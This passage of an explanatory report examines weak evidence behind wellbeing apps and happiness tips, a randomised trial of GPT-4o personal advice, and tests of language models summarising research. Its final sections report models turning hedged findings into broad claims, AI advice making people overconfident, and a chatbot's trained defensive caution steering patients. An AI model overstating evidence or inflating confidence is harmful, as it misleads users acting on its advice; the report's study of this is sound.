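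The gap between those two figures makes sense, because an intention-to-treat analysis needs a final score for everyone, and researchers have to estimate the scores of leavers they can't reach. In the example, estimates based on the app users who stayed would give the 40 leavers an improvement of 4 points each, and the false effect of 0.32 would return, now labelled an intention-to-treat result. Assuming the leavers hadn't changed since the start would give the right answer here, but only because they really had not improved. *Differential attrition and engagement in randomized controlled trials*, a review of workplace programmes, also makes the point that statistical methods can correct uneven dropout if researchers know what caused it. The safest remedy is to keep asking people how they feel after they stop using the app.

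Reports based on an app's own users have a worse version of this problem. *Improving Mental Health and Well-Being Through the Paradym App* reports significant improvements in anxiety, depression and wellbeing, but only among the 787 of 3,237 users who repeated the questionnaires. Nobody knows how the other 2,450 felt. There was also no control group, so some of the improvement could be regression to the mean.

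### How low use shrinks the benefit

Even a perfectly analysed trial measures an app's effect at the level of use that the trial produced. Suppose an app helps only people who use it as intended, and 62% of trial participants do so. If the average effect across all participants is 0.28, the effect on those who use it as intended is 0.28 ÷ 0.62, or about 0.45. If the proportion who use it as intended is a quarter as large outside the trial, the average effect on everyone who installs it is about 0.07, or a third of a PHQ-9 point. Of a million people who install it, about 20,000 would improve because of the app, compared with 87,000 at the trial's level of use.

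This estimate is pessimistic because it assumes that partial use brings no benefit. Few trials have tested that assumption. *User engagement in clinical trials of digital mental health interventions* reviewed 184 articles on self-guided programmes, most of them delivered through websites. Every main analysis ignored how much people had used the programme, which is the correct way to measure the effect of offering it. Only 19 articles added an estimate that took use into account, and 17 of those used methods that are more open to bias, according to the review.

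The extra estimates were only slightly larger. In per-protocol analyses, which keep only people who used the programme as planned, the review's pooled effect was 0.18 instead of 0.14. Two trials used a sounder method, which keeps the randomised groups intact and estimates the effect on people who would use the programme properly if offered it. Their pooled effect rose from 0.16 to 0.19, and the confidence interval included zero. If these figures are typical, low use explains only part of why the average benefit is small.

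### Whether people leave because they feel better

Leaving an app may often be a good sign, since someone who has learned a breathing exercise no longer needs an app to do it. Baumel and colleagues raise this possibility, and their data fit it. The median breathing app had no users left on day 30, compared with 4.7% for meditation apps, which people are meant to use repeatedly. Other people may return only when they need to. Mental's users with more than one session waited an average of 13 days between sessions, so most of them would have been absent on any particular day.

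The explanation is much less convincing for depression. Daily use of the apps that Baumel and colleagues studied fell by more than 80% between day 1 and day 10, which is too fast for most people to have recovered. The May 2026 paper on post-traumatic symptoms also cites a review that found 19 studies of how severity relates to use. Most linked more severe symptoms, especially depression and fatigue, to lower use, so the people who stop may often be those who needed the most help.

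In trials, people who used an app more tended to improve slightly more, whereas we would expect the reverse if recovery were the main reason for leaving. Linardon, Torous and colleagues (2025) pooled 13 trials in *Association between user engagement and clinical outcomes in smartphone apps* and found a correlation of 0.16 between use and improvement, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation shows that use can account for less than 3% of the differences in improvement. Another seven trials reported no significant link but gave no figure. When the team counted these as zero, the correlation fell to 0.11.

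An older review, *Effect of Engagement With Digital Interventions on Mental Health Outcomes*, found stronger correlations across digital programmes in general, 0.23 for unguided programmes and 0.30 for guided ones. One reason to be cautious about all these numbers is that researchers can choose among many measures of use. Linardon and colleagues counted more than 40, including logins, minutes and completed exercises. They list 89 links between a measure of use and a symptom, of which 16 were statistically significant. That is more than we would expect by chance, but most of the measures did not predict improvement.

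A correlation also can't show that use caused the improvement. People may keep using an app because they are getting better, or because they have the energy and motivation that would have helped them anyway. Frequent use can even be a bad sign. McAlister and colleagues acknowledge that people may return to a chatbot because they rely on it too much, and users returned for another session after about 88% of the sessions they gave the lowest rating.

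Linardon and colleagues therefore call for trials that randomly assign people to different amounts of use. The trials of Limbic Care and of AI feedback in the Japanese internet course come close, because in each one a randomly assigned feature increased use but did not reduce depression any further. The feature also changed the product itself, so these trials don't rule out a benefit from using the same app more.

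### What keeps people using an app

Human contact is the factor most consistently linked to lower dropout. Liu and colleagues found lower dropout in trials that offered it, and Jabir and colleagues found higher dropout from chatbots without human support. In a pilot trial of the app Vira (*Engagement, Acceptability, and Effectiveness of the Self-Care and Coach-Supported Versions*), use fell in both groups for three weeks, then levelled off among people with a coach and kept falling among those without one. Over 90 days, the median coached user was active on 63 days and the median uncoached user on 45.5. With only 55 people in the trial, the difference in active days was not statistically significant.

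Symptom tracking also seems to help keep people using an app. Chatbots with a tracker lost fewer participants. In Baumel and colleagues' data, trackers kept 6.1% of users on day 30, nearly twice the figure for the median app. Two peer-support apps did best, at 8.9%, but two apps are too few to generalize from. Trackers give people a reason to return every day to record their mood, so higher retention doesn't necessarily mean that more people are being treated.

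The evidence on persuasive design, which includes reminders, praise, rewards and personalisation, is contradictory. Wu, Scult and colleagues (2021), in *Smartphone apps for depression and anxiety*, found that apps with more of these features had larger effects on symptoms, but fewer of their users completed the study. The team's exploratory analyses did not support the explanation that these users left because they had recovered sooner. *Sustained engagement with a digital youth mental health platform* cites a more recent meta-analysis that found no significant relationship between persuasive design and engagement. Turning exercises into a game may increase dropout, since Scimex reports lower dropout in trials without game features.

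Nearly all of these findings come from comparing different trials, so effects credited to an app's features may be due to other differences, such as how ill the users were or how much the researchers paid them. Coaching is the most plausible remedy, but each additional user needs some of a coach's time, so an app that depends on coaching loses much of its cost advantage.

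## Five popular happiness tips and the studies behind them

Magazines and websites advise people to become happier by keeping a gratitude list, meditating or going for a run. Psychologists have tested this kind of advice in hundreds of experiments. In a July 2023 paper in Nature Human Behaviour, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn of the University of British Columbia checked those experiments against two current research standards. Only about one in nine met either standard.

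### How Folk and Dunn chose the tips and the studies

According to Science News' *Time in nature or exercise is touted for happiness* (2023), the work began when a journalist asked Dunn how rigorous the research behind happiness tips was, and she realised she didn't know. She and Folk searched Google for phrases such as "how to be happy" and coded the media stories they found by the strategies each recommended. The five most common were gratitude, sociability, exercise, mindfulness or meditation, and time in nature.

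They then looked for experiments that measured subjective wellbeing, which covers both people's emotions and how satisfied they are with their lives, according to LAist's *The Science Of Happiness Sounds Great. But Is The Research Solid?* TIME reports that the search began with more than 22,000 papers. Only 494 compared a strategy with a proper control group and left out special groups such as people with depression. Nautilus' *Bummer* (2023) gives the number of studies as 532, probably because some papers report more than one experiment.

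Folk and Dunn asked whether each experiment had enough participants to be well powered and whether it was preregistered. They kept 57 papers, which must be the ones that met at least one of these standards, because they include exercise studies, none of which were preregistered. Science News reports that only a handful met both. TIME and What Works Centre for Wellbeing's *Growing a stronger evidence base for happiness* (2023) wrongly describe all 57 as meeting both.

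The table combines counts from Science News, LAist and Nautilus. The count for gratitude letters comes from *Individual Differences in the Affective Experience of Writing a Gratitude Letter* (Vannoy, Walsh and colleagues, 2026).

| Tip | Experiments that met a standard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | Two on gratitude letters met both; others met one | Better mood for a short time, with some null or mixed results |
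| Sociability | Two on talking to strangers met both; a few others met at least one | Better mood |
| Exercise | 12 large, none preregistered | Better mood after one session, mostly no benefit from longer programmes |
| Meditation | 8 large, 1 preregistered | Six of the large ones favourable, the preregistered one not |
| Nature | 4 large, none preregistered | Some benefit, which expectations could explain |

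### What preregistration prevents

Suppose that a walk in the woods does nothing for happiness. A researcher compares walkers with a control group on mood, life satisfaction, stress, energy and loneliness. Each comparison has a 5% chance of reaching statistical significance by luck. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Measuring all five again a week later makes ten comparisons and raises the chance to 40%. About half of these false positives would make the walk look harmful, but the chance that at least one makes it look helpful is still 22%. The researcher can then publish that result and leave out the other nine.

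Real outcomes such as mood and life satisfaction tend to rise and fall together, which lowers these figures. But researchers can also exclude some participants, adjust for age or analyse men and women separately, and each choice adds another chance of finding an effect by luck. Most researchers who do this don't intend to deceive. Nautilus reports that about 67% of psychologists admitted to such practices before the field began to reform around 2011.

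Researchers who preregister a study must name the main outcome and the analysis before seeing the data. This keeps the risk of a false positive for that outcome at the usual 5%, and readers can tell which other results came from exploring the data afterwards. Preregistration doesn't solve the problems of small samples, so Folk and Dunn checked sample size separately.

Neither standard removes the effect of expectations on self-rated mood. Folk and Dunn raise this concern about the nature experiments, but it applies to all five tips.

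### What the better experiments found

Five of the 12 large exercise experiments found that people felt happier after a single session, but only compared with dull activities such as sitting in silence or watching a documentary about bookbinding. Boring tasks can lower mood, so part of the difference may come from the control group feeling worse. The results for regular exercise were weaker. Nautilus reports that one large study found a benefit from a long-term programme, while five others, lasting two weeks to a year, found none.

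Most of the experiments that found benefits from meditation tested mindfulness-based stress reduction, a course that includes group discussion. Participants may therefore have benefited from meeting other people regularly. A fair test would compare them with a group that met just as often but didn't meditate.

In the sociability experiments, researchers tested something narrower than the usual advice to be more sociable. Participants talked to strangers or tried to act more extroverted. TIME notes that the studies did not examine spending more time with close friends and family, which is how many people would understand the advice.

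The evidence favoured both gratitude lists and gratitude letters, and lists had helped people in several cultures. TIME adds that gratitude and sociability each improved mood only temporarily.

### Kindness, money and the second review

For an article in the Annual Review of Psychology, Folk and Dunn then collected preregistered experiments on any strategy for raising happiness, instead of starting from a list of popular tips. Scientific American's *Here's the Happiness Research that Stands Up to Scrutiny* reports that they found 48 papers.

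Random acts of kindness did poorly in Folk and Dunn's review. In one recent experiment, participants spent four weeks doing kind things for others, doing kind things for themselves, or listing what they had done each day. Those who were kind to others ended up no happier than the rest. The review did find support for spending money on other people, so some forms of generosity may help. It found no clear benefit from volunteering or meditation, although only two preregistered meditation studies qualified. No studies of exercise or nature qualified.

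Three preregistered studies supported the advice to be more sociable. In one, 71 adults spent a week trying to be bold, talkative and outgoing, while another 76 tried to be quiet and modest. The first group reported better moods, though natural introverts benefited less. With fewer than 80 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.46 standard deviations or more, so the true benefit may be smaller than the reported one. It is also unclear how much of the difference came from the second group feeling worse when they held back.

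The review found stronger evidence for giving people cash, especially those who have little. Cash raised life satisfaction, which is harder to change than an afternoon's mood. But this is advice for governments and charities, not a tip individuals can follow, which may be why it doesn't appear in articles about how to be happy.

Most effects in the preregistered studies were small, partly because the researchers could no longer pick whichever analysis gave the most favorable result. Dunn compares the effects to losing about four pounds on a diet.

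Research on smiling shows why a failed replication may not settle a question. In 1988, researchers asked 92 students to hold a pen in their teeth, which forces a kind of grin, and found that they rated cartoons as slightly funnier. Seventeen laboratories repeated the test with 1,894 people and found no such effect. A later preregistered project with nearly 4,000 people also found no effect from the pen, but participants who copied a natural smile reported a better mood.

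### Larger tests of gratitude

Later studies of gratitude have been much larger. *A multinational megastudy of the effects of gratitude practices on subjective well-being* (Coles, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compared six brief gratitude practices with three control tasks among 10,696 people in 34 countries. The gratitude practices raised positive feelings by 0.37 standard deviations and life satisfaction by 0.12. They also made people feel slightly more indebted (0.15). The team measured these effects immediately after the exercise, so the results don't show whether they lasted into the following week.

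The benefit varied from country to country. *Mega-study analyzes the impact of gratitude interventions* (Jones, 2026) reports a larger effect in Mexico and almost none in Norway. Across outcomes, the standard deviation of the true effects between countries (tau) ranged from 0.10 to 0.19. Even with the lowest tau, the effect on life satisfaction in a new country would probably fall between −0.08 and 0.32. For positive feelings, the highest tau gives a range from about zero to 0.74. Coles and colleagues therefore conclude that someone who introduces these practices in a randomly chosen country can expect more positive feelings, but can't count on the other benefits.

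Jones also reports that writing and sending a message to someone had the largest effect of the six practices and that listing five things to be grateful for had the smallest, although the list is the most popular.

A preregistered experiment by some of the same researchers helps to explain this. In *The efficacy of seven gratitude interventions for promoting subjective well-being*, Dang, Coles and colleagues (2025) assigned 1,579 Americans to one of seven gratitude tasks or one of four control tasks, which took about three minutes on average. People who listed five things they were grateful for felt better than those who only answered the questionnaires, but not clearly better than those who listed five interesting events. Some of the benefit of a gratitude list may come from thinking about anything pleasant or interesting for a few minutes. However, people who wrote gratitude letters or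 text messages felt better than those in all four control groups.

The team compared every pair of the 11 tasks, making 55 comparisons for each outcome. Unless the researchers corrected for the number of tests, two or three of those comparisons would be significant by luck even if no task had any effect. Preregistration doesn't prevent this, but letters and texts also produced more positive feelings than all four controls in the team's four earlier experiments with 1,155 people.

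*A Mobile App–Based Gratitude Intervention's Effect on Mental Well-Being in University Students* describes an early review of 12 studies in which gratitude exercises worked better than writing about recent hassles but no better than any other control task. Listing hassles left people in a worse mood than doing nothing.

The exercise may also make some people feel worse, even if it helps slightly on average. Vannoy and colleagues combined data on 487 people who wrote a gratitude letter and sorted them by how their feelings changed. In one group, which they called "Backfired", positive feelings fell and negative feelings rose. But these people had started out relatively happy, while those whose negative feelings eased had started out with more negative feelings. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern even if the letter did nothing, and the analysis had no control group to rule it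 out.

### Whether the bar was too high

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review of happiness-increasing strategies in mentally healthy people*, several scientists objected to the 2023 review. Geoffrey Bird, a neuroscientist at Oxford, said he wasn't really concerned by it. He argued that preregistration "doesn't magically make a bad study good" and that a study without it isn't necessarily bad. He also said researchers can combine small studies to estimate how well something works. Peter Malinowski, a psychologist who studies meditation and teaches Buddhism, similarly defended existing meta-analyses.

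Bird is right that a preregistered study can have a poor comparison group or measure the wrong thing. Pooling small studies also solves the problem of low power, since the total sample may be very large, but it doesn't correct selective reporting, which pushes all the results in the same direction.

Gratitude is a rare case where a pooled estimate can be checked against a megastudy. *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of gratitude interventions on well-being across cultures* (Choi, Cha and colleagues, 2025) combined 163 samples averaging about 150 people each. It found a small effect on wellbeing of 0.19 (confidence interval 0.15 to 0.22), with little sign of publication bias. The megastudy later found effects of 0.37 for positive feelings and 0.12 for life satisfaction, so the older, smaller studies were not greatly misleading. Four of the five people who ran the meta-analysis also worked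 on the megastudy, but the agreement still supports Bird's position.

The same check isn't yet possible for exercise, because the two reviews by Folk and Dunn found no preregistered experiments on it. Pooled estimates of its effect also disagree. *Collective resonance* cites a review of 120 studies in which physical activity improved subjective wellbeing by 0.21. *A systematic review and network meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials*, which covers 183 trials of ways to improve wellbeing, gives 0.42 for exercise and between 0.41 and 0.49 for yoga, for mindfulness and compassion training, and for positive psychology. If the higher figures are right, exercise and meditation help people more than gratitude does, and Folk and Dunn's standards obscure that difference. But the ranking could be reversed if selective reporting and weak comparisons produced much of the 0.42.

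Puterman, Zieff and Stoner (2024) published a more formal critique, *Strength of evidence for five happiness strategies*. They object to Folk and Dunn's definition of happiness, search terms and inclusion criteria, and call the conclusions "premature and misleading". They also note that Folk and Dunn did not register their own review. This criticism is fair, since the review asks others to preregister and reviewers can also change their criteria after seeing which studies they would exclude. The review's count of preregistered studies is easier to defend than its interpretation, because a critic who knows of a missed experiment can name it.

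Folk and Dunn do not claim that the tips fail. Dunn told Science News that she works out every day and it puts her in a good mood. Bruce Hood, a psychologist at Bristol who welcomed the review, said the recommendations should count as tentative until better studies exist. Dunn and Folk are now leading a worldwide experiment to compare strategies directly. Positive News' *What's the true secret to happiness?* reports that the experiment grew out of their review.

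### Exercise as a treatment for depression

The 2023 review left out people with mental health problems, and Til Wykes of King's College London warned readers not to apply its pessimistic conclusions to that group. Simon Goldberg, who studies meditation at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, told Scientific American that the review's strict criteria had excluded hundreds of studies, and that meditation training clearly reduces anxiety and depression.

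Many trials have tested exercise as a treatment for depression. *Comparative effects of structured exercise protocols on depression and anxiety symptoms* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) pooled 23 comparisons of supervised exercise with no exercise, covering 1,830 adults who had a diagnosis or raised symptoms. Exercise reduced depressive symptoms by 0.67 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.37 to 0.97). On a PHQ-9 with a standard deviation of 5 points, that is about 3.4 points, more than twice the average benefit of an app.

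Results varied greatly between trials (I² = 88%). If the trials had roughly equal weight, the published figures imply that the true effect in a new trial could range from 0.8 standard deviations worse than no exercise to 2.1 better. Most of the trials were small, with a median of 63 people per comparison and only one comparison with more than 138.

The tests for publication bias gave mixed results. Egger's test found that the funnel plot was lopsided (P = .017). Trim-and-fill added no missing trials, and another regression found no link between a trial's precision and its effect (P = .93). Zhang and colleagues conclude that the result is generally robust but accept that publication bias is possible. None of these tests is very reliable when trial results vary this much.

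In another check, they left out one trial at a time and report that the effect on depression then ranged from 0.47 to 0.57, entirely below the headline figure of 0.67. Some of those results should normally be above 0.67, because removing an unusually weak trial raises the average. The headline figure and the range probably come from different calculations, and the real average may be closer to 0.5.

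The blinding was also weaker than the ratings suggest. Zhang and colleagues judged that 17 of the 23 comparisons had blinded the people who assessed the outcome. But all except two measured depression with a self-report questionnaire, so the people assessing the outcome were the participants, who knew whether they had exercised.

The review also ranks eight kinds of exercise through a network meta-analysis, which can compare treatments that no trial has tested against each other. For example, if trials have compared yoga with no exercise and tai chi with no exercise, the difference between the two results gives an estimate for yoga against tai chi. Yoga ranked first for depression, but its estimated advantage over no exercise was 1.95 with an interval from −0.30 to 4.21, and the intervals for the other seven kinds also included zero. The abstract's statement that all kinds of exercise were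 effective goes beyond these results.

Under GRADE, reviewers would probably lower the certainty of the evidence by one level for risk of bias and another for the unexplained variation. The certainty would then be low, so they would say that exercise "may" reduce depressive symptoms compared with no exercise. The review is not good evidence for recommending yoga over running to a depressed person.

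### How far popularity tracked evidence

Support for the five tips ranged from several preregistered experiments to none. Their popularity seems to have matched the amount of research better than its quality. About 95% of the studies on exercise, meditation and nature had too few participants. Only 24 had enough, so there must have been more than 400 studies on these three tips. That leaves roughly a hundred on gratitude and sociability, which have better evidence. Folk told TIME that the older studies were the best available then, so the journalists who relied on them had some basis for their advice.

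The evidence supports gratitude's popularity reasonably well. A short gratitude exercise probably improves mood for a while, but a lasting gain in life satisfaction is much less certain. The popular version is a list of things to be grateful for, but sending someone a message of thanks works better.

Being sociable also belongs among the five, but the few experiments on it don't fully support the usual advice to see more of friends and family.

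Exercise is worth recommending for physical health, and it may help people with depression. But the evidence that it makes healthy people lastingly happier is weaker than its popularity as a happiness tip suggests.

The gap is wider for meditation. Healthy people may well benefit from a mindfulness course, but the large experiments can't show that the meditation itself causes the benefit. Patients with anxiety or depression have more reason to try meditation.

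Time in nature has the weakest support of the five. A newer experiment, *Nature-Based Therapy*, found that negative mood fell after time in nature, after mindfulness and after the two together, and that the combination was not significantly better than nature alone. A walk in a park is cheap and pleasant, so weak evidence is no reason to avoid one. Dunn worries about people with jobs and children who may have only 20 minutes to themselves on a typical weekday. If they have read that nature makes everybody happier and it doesn't work for them, they may conclude that nothing can make them happier.

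## A trial in which people followed AI advice and felt no better for it

Many people take their problems to a general AI assistant instead of a wellbeing app. In a survey for the comparison site Uswitch, reported in Advanced Television's *Research* (2026), 43% of British adults had asked a chatbot for personal advice, and 18% had acted on it without a second opinion. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested this kind of advice in a randomised trial. Most participants said they followed it, but two to three weeks later they felt no better than people who had chatted with the same model about their hobbies.

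### How the trial worked

*People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with a sample of 2,302 adults that broadly matched the British population. Two of the researchers worked at Limbic, whose therapy app competes with general chatbots for users.

Each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and filled in questionnaires about mood and wellbeing. The team then randomly assigned everyone to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in May 2024. Participants in eight groups discussed a personal problem on their chosen topic, while the ninth group, of about 250 people, discussed a hobby or interest.

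The eight advice groups covered every combination of three settings (2 × 2 × 2):

- Safety: the model received either a short instruction to keep the user safe or a long one that demanded best-practice advice grounded in evidence.
- Actionability: it could give any helpful advice, as a good friend would, or had to suggest specific steps, as a therapist might.
- Personalisation: it either had the participant's demographic details and questionnaire answers or did not.

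This design is efficient because each setting divides the advice groups in half. Every comparison is between roughly 1,000 people and another 1,000.

About 95% of participants returned for the follow-up, which paid £18 an hour instead of £12. Dropout did not differ between the groups, so it is unlikely to have distorted the results as it can in app trials.

### How many people followed the advice

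At the follow-up, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice. The hobby group also received advice, because GPT-4o makes suggestions whatever the topic, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed it.

The 75.6% figure probably overstates how much the model changed people's behavior. Someone who already meant to walk more can truthfully report following advice to walk more. The team relied on participants' own reports, and every group received at least some advice, so we can't tell how many people would have done the same without the advice.

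Personalisation was the only setting that clearly affected how many people followed the advice, raising the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.2 to 8 percentage points, so the true effect could be close to zero. Requiring evidence-based advice made no clear difference to how many people followed it or how they felt later. Luettgau and colleagues did not measure whether this requirement made the advice better supported, so little can be concluded about the value of better evidence.

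People also followed advice when more was at stake. The team had GPT-4o rate the main suggestion in each conversation by how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming it was. More than 60% of people followed suggestions with high or very high stakes, and 62% of those with the most severe problems followed the advice. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users do not adjust their reliance on AI to the possible consequences.

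That conclusion is plausible but goes somewhat beyond the data. High-stakes advice can be good advice, and the trial did not test whether people followed sound suggestions more often than poor ones. Within three weeks, "following" advice to change career may also mean only updating a CV.

### Why the hobby group matters

The team combined 90 questionnaire items on mood, symptoms, sleep, work and social life into one wellbeing score. Such scores normally have a standard deviation of about 1, so we can read differences between groups much like effect sizes.

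Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, relative to their starting scores (interval −0.15 to −0.03). By the follow-up, the difference was −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04), so a lasting advantage of more than 0.04 is unlikely. The average app in the meta-analysis of 176 trials reduced depression by 0.28, but people used those apps for weeks, and the trials measured one kind of symptom rather than general wellbeing.

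Luettgau and colleagues write in their abstract that personal advice "temporarily reduced well-being". This is easy to misread, because the 0.09 is a difference from the hobby group. Elsewhere they describe a brief lift after both kinds of conversation. People who discussed a problem apparently felt a little better afterwards, but less so than those who talked about football or gardening.

A before-and-after study of the advice groups alone would have concluded that AI advice improved wellbeing if it had stopped on the first day. With a follow-up, it would have found that the average benefit faded, but it could still have reported a lasting gain among people who followed the advice. The table shows the same pattern in the hobby group.

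| Result | Discussed a problem | Discussed a hobby |
|---|---|---|
| Followers' extra gain in wellbeing, same day | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Followers' extra gain in wellbeing, 2–3 weeks later | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Followers' higher rating of whether the advice made them feel better (5-point scale) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Symptoms clearly worse at follow-up | About 6–8% | About 6–8% |

In the first row, people who would later follow the advice already felt better than the others on the day of the conversation, before they could have acted on it. Some of their later advantage must therefore come from existing differences, such as how motivated or hopeful they were. Comparing followers with non-followers has the same weakness as a completer analysis.

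The last row shows how the trial could have overstated harm without the hobby group. It counts people who worsened by at least two points, or crossed the cut-off for a likely disorder, on two short questionnaires about depression and anxiety. One chatbot user in 15 got worse by this measure, but similar numbers did after talking about a hobby, so most of these changes probably reflect ordinary ups and downs.

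### What the null result leaves open

The hobby chat was an active control, like ChatGPT in the ChatMind trial, and it may have done people some good. They got 20 minutes of friendly attention and suggestions for things they enjoy, and most of them then tried the suggestions. Discussing a problem with GPT-4o had no lasting advantage over the hobby chat. We don't know whether either conversation was better than none, although average wellbeing in both groups returned to roughly where it had started.

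The Popular Science headline *Stop asking AI for life advice* goes much further than the trial's result. A person might reasonably use an assistant to prepare for a job interview or understand a symptom, and be glad of the help, even if they score no higher on a general wellbeing scale three weeks later.

The participants were also ordinary members of the public, most of them with fairly minor problems, and each had only one conversation. People in distress who talk to a chatbot every night could fare better or worse. A filter checked each reply and replaced any that looked harmful. Without it, 22 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful message. This count is uncertain because the professionals whose ratings trained the filter often disagreed about what was harmful.

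The age of the model matters less than it first seems. The team has since enlarged the trial to 6,474 people and added two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and the much newer Gemini 3 Pro. According to a Japanese summary, ぱふぅ家のホームページ's *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026), 75% to 79% of people in each advice condition followed the advice, compared with 55.4% in the hobby group. With all three models, wellbeing rose briefly in both the advice and hobby groups, then returned to its earlier level.

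Both groups in the trial talked to an AI, so it could not show whether using AI at all does harm. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* by asking 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group and met more people in person. Some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to the AI. The loneliness result was only modestly significant (P = .03), and participants knew which group they were in. Still, even harmless advice from an assistant could leave people lonelier if it replaces a conversation with a friend.

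### Personalisation and repeated advice

Commercial assistants can store months of conversations, so they may have far more information about a user than GPT-4o had in this trial. Luettgau and colleagues therefore suggest that the four-point increase they found could be a lower bound on the effect of personalisation.

A newer Google DeepMind trial, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), gives some reason for doubt. It analysed 992 people who discussed their relationships with a chatbot once a day for five days. One version of the chatbot had a profile based on a long survey, another had summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third had no personal information. After the first session, people were less willing to take the chatbot's advice if it had the survey profile (by 0.39 points) or the summaries (by 0.34) than if it had no personal information. Willingness then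 rose in all three groups. The paper's estimates imply that by the fifth day the gap had narrowed to about 0.19 points for the survey profile and 0.26 for the summaries.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot knows them before they have got used to it. But on the first day the memory version had no memories to use, only instructions on how to personalise its replies, and it put people off almost as much as the version with a full profile. The wording of the instructions is therefore a likelier cause, as the team acknowledges in a footnote.

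The two trials also measured different things. In one, people reported weeks later what they had done, and in the other they said how they felt about the advice that day. Neither trial found a large effect of personalisation, so it probably matters less than one might expect, at least in the simple forms tested so far. The DeepMind team also gave participants a task in which the chatbot made impossible suggestions, and those who had used a personalised version accepted no more of these suggestions than the others did.

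Repeated use seemed to matter more. Over the five days, people in every group came to feel closer to the chatbot and to see it as more competent and useful. But everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so these are before-and-after changes that could partly come from answering the same questions every day.

### Advice that sounds good

People may follow AI advice so readily because it compares well with the alternatives they know. For *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 50 posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline and collected four replies to each: the top-rated comment, another highly rated comment, and answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5. They asked 161 teachers, coaches, counsellors and human resources staff to judge the replies without knowing who had written them. The raters placed both models' answers above the best human comments, and by a wider margin when they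 considered which advice would do the most good over several months.

The raters were predicting that benefit, because nobody in the study followed the advice. Length may also have helped the models' ratings, since a longer reply can easily seem more thorough. For the 25 posts in a second experiment, GPT-4o's replies averaged 191 words and the top Reddit comments averaged 113.

The British trial also used GPT-4o, and most people followed its advice but gained no lasting advantage over the hobby group. The trial and the ratings covered different topics, so the trial doesn't prove the raters wrong. But neither raters' approval nor users' willingness to act on advice can replace measuring outcomes.

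### When confidence is higher than the evidence

The British trial suggests that many people act on an assistant's advice, so overstated confidence can affect how they spend their time and whether they look for other help. An example is saying that a breathing exercise "will" reduce anxiety when the evidence supports only "may".

Confident answers can also stop people from recognising what they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro ran five experiments with 3,132 people, according to PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek*. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's shirts, which the AI often got wrong. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when people had the AI's advice, the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3% and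 accuracy fell from 27% to 9%. The near disappearance of "I don't know" is the more important finding, because bad advice can be expected to lower accuracy. People may be more careful about their health than about film trivia, but the high-stakes results in the British trial give little reason to expect this.

A widely used model can also push many people in the same direction. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a healthcare experiment in which patients with access to a chatbot made different requests of their doctors and were less inclined to follow medical advice. The paper attributes the direction of these changes to the defensive caution that developers had trained into the model. Language models are often overconfident, and a tendency to oversell wellbeing practices could spread in the same way.

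None of these studies compared the same wellbeing advice stated with more and with less confidence, so nobody knows how many people would decide not to follow advice because it said "may". There is some evidence that the reasons given for advice affect whether people follow it. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it was poorly justified.

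## Whether language models can tell strong evidence from weak

To say "may" about weakly supported practices and "probably" about better supported ones, an AI assistant must report a study's limitations along with its results and recognize when a claim rests on poor studies. In tests, language models often did neither. Most of these tests used medical questions instead of wellbeing advice, and companies have since replaced the commercial models tested.

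### How a summary loses a study's limits

Suppose a paper reports that "among 80 students, those who used the app for two weeks reported slightly less anxiety than those on a waiting list". A model might summarise this as "the app reduces anxiety in students". The summary leaves out the sample size, the two weeks, the comparison with a waiting list, the word "slightly" and the fact that the students rated their own anxiety. It also changes the past tense to the present, which turns a report about 80 people into a claim about students in general.

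*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by 10 language models with the scientific texts they summarised. Peters and Chin-Yee called a conclusion broad if it described a whole category of people or things without giving a number, used the present tense, or recommended an action. The table shows how many conclusions were broad when models summarised 100 abstracts from medical journals. Only 20 of the original abstracts had a broad conclusion.

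| Model | Broad conclusions, plain request | Broad conclusions, request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Peters and Chin-Yee report that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. They subtracted the 20 abstracts that were already broad from each model's count, which lowered DeepSeek's from 46 to 26 and Llama's from 93 to 73.

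Asking for accuracy made most models less faithful. A prompt that included the words "do not introduce any inaccuracies" roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion across the models, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, much as people told not to think of something tend to think of it, but they did not test this explanation. Lowering the temperature, which makes a model's wording less random, helped. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, but many chat apps don't let users change the temperature.

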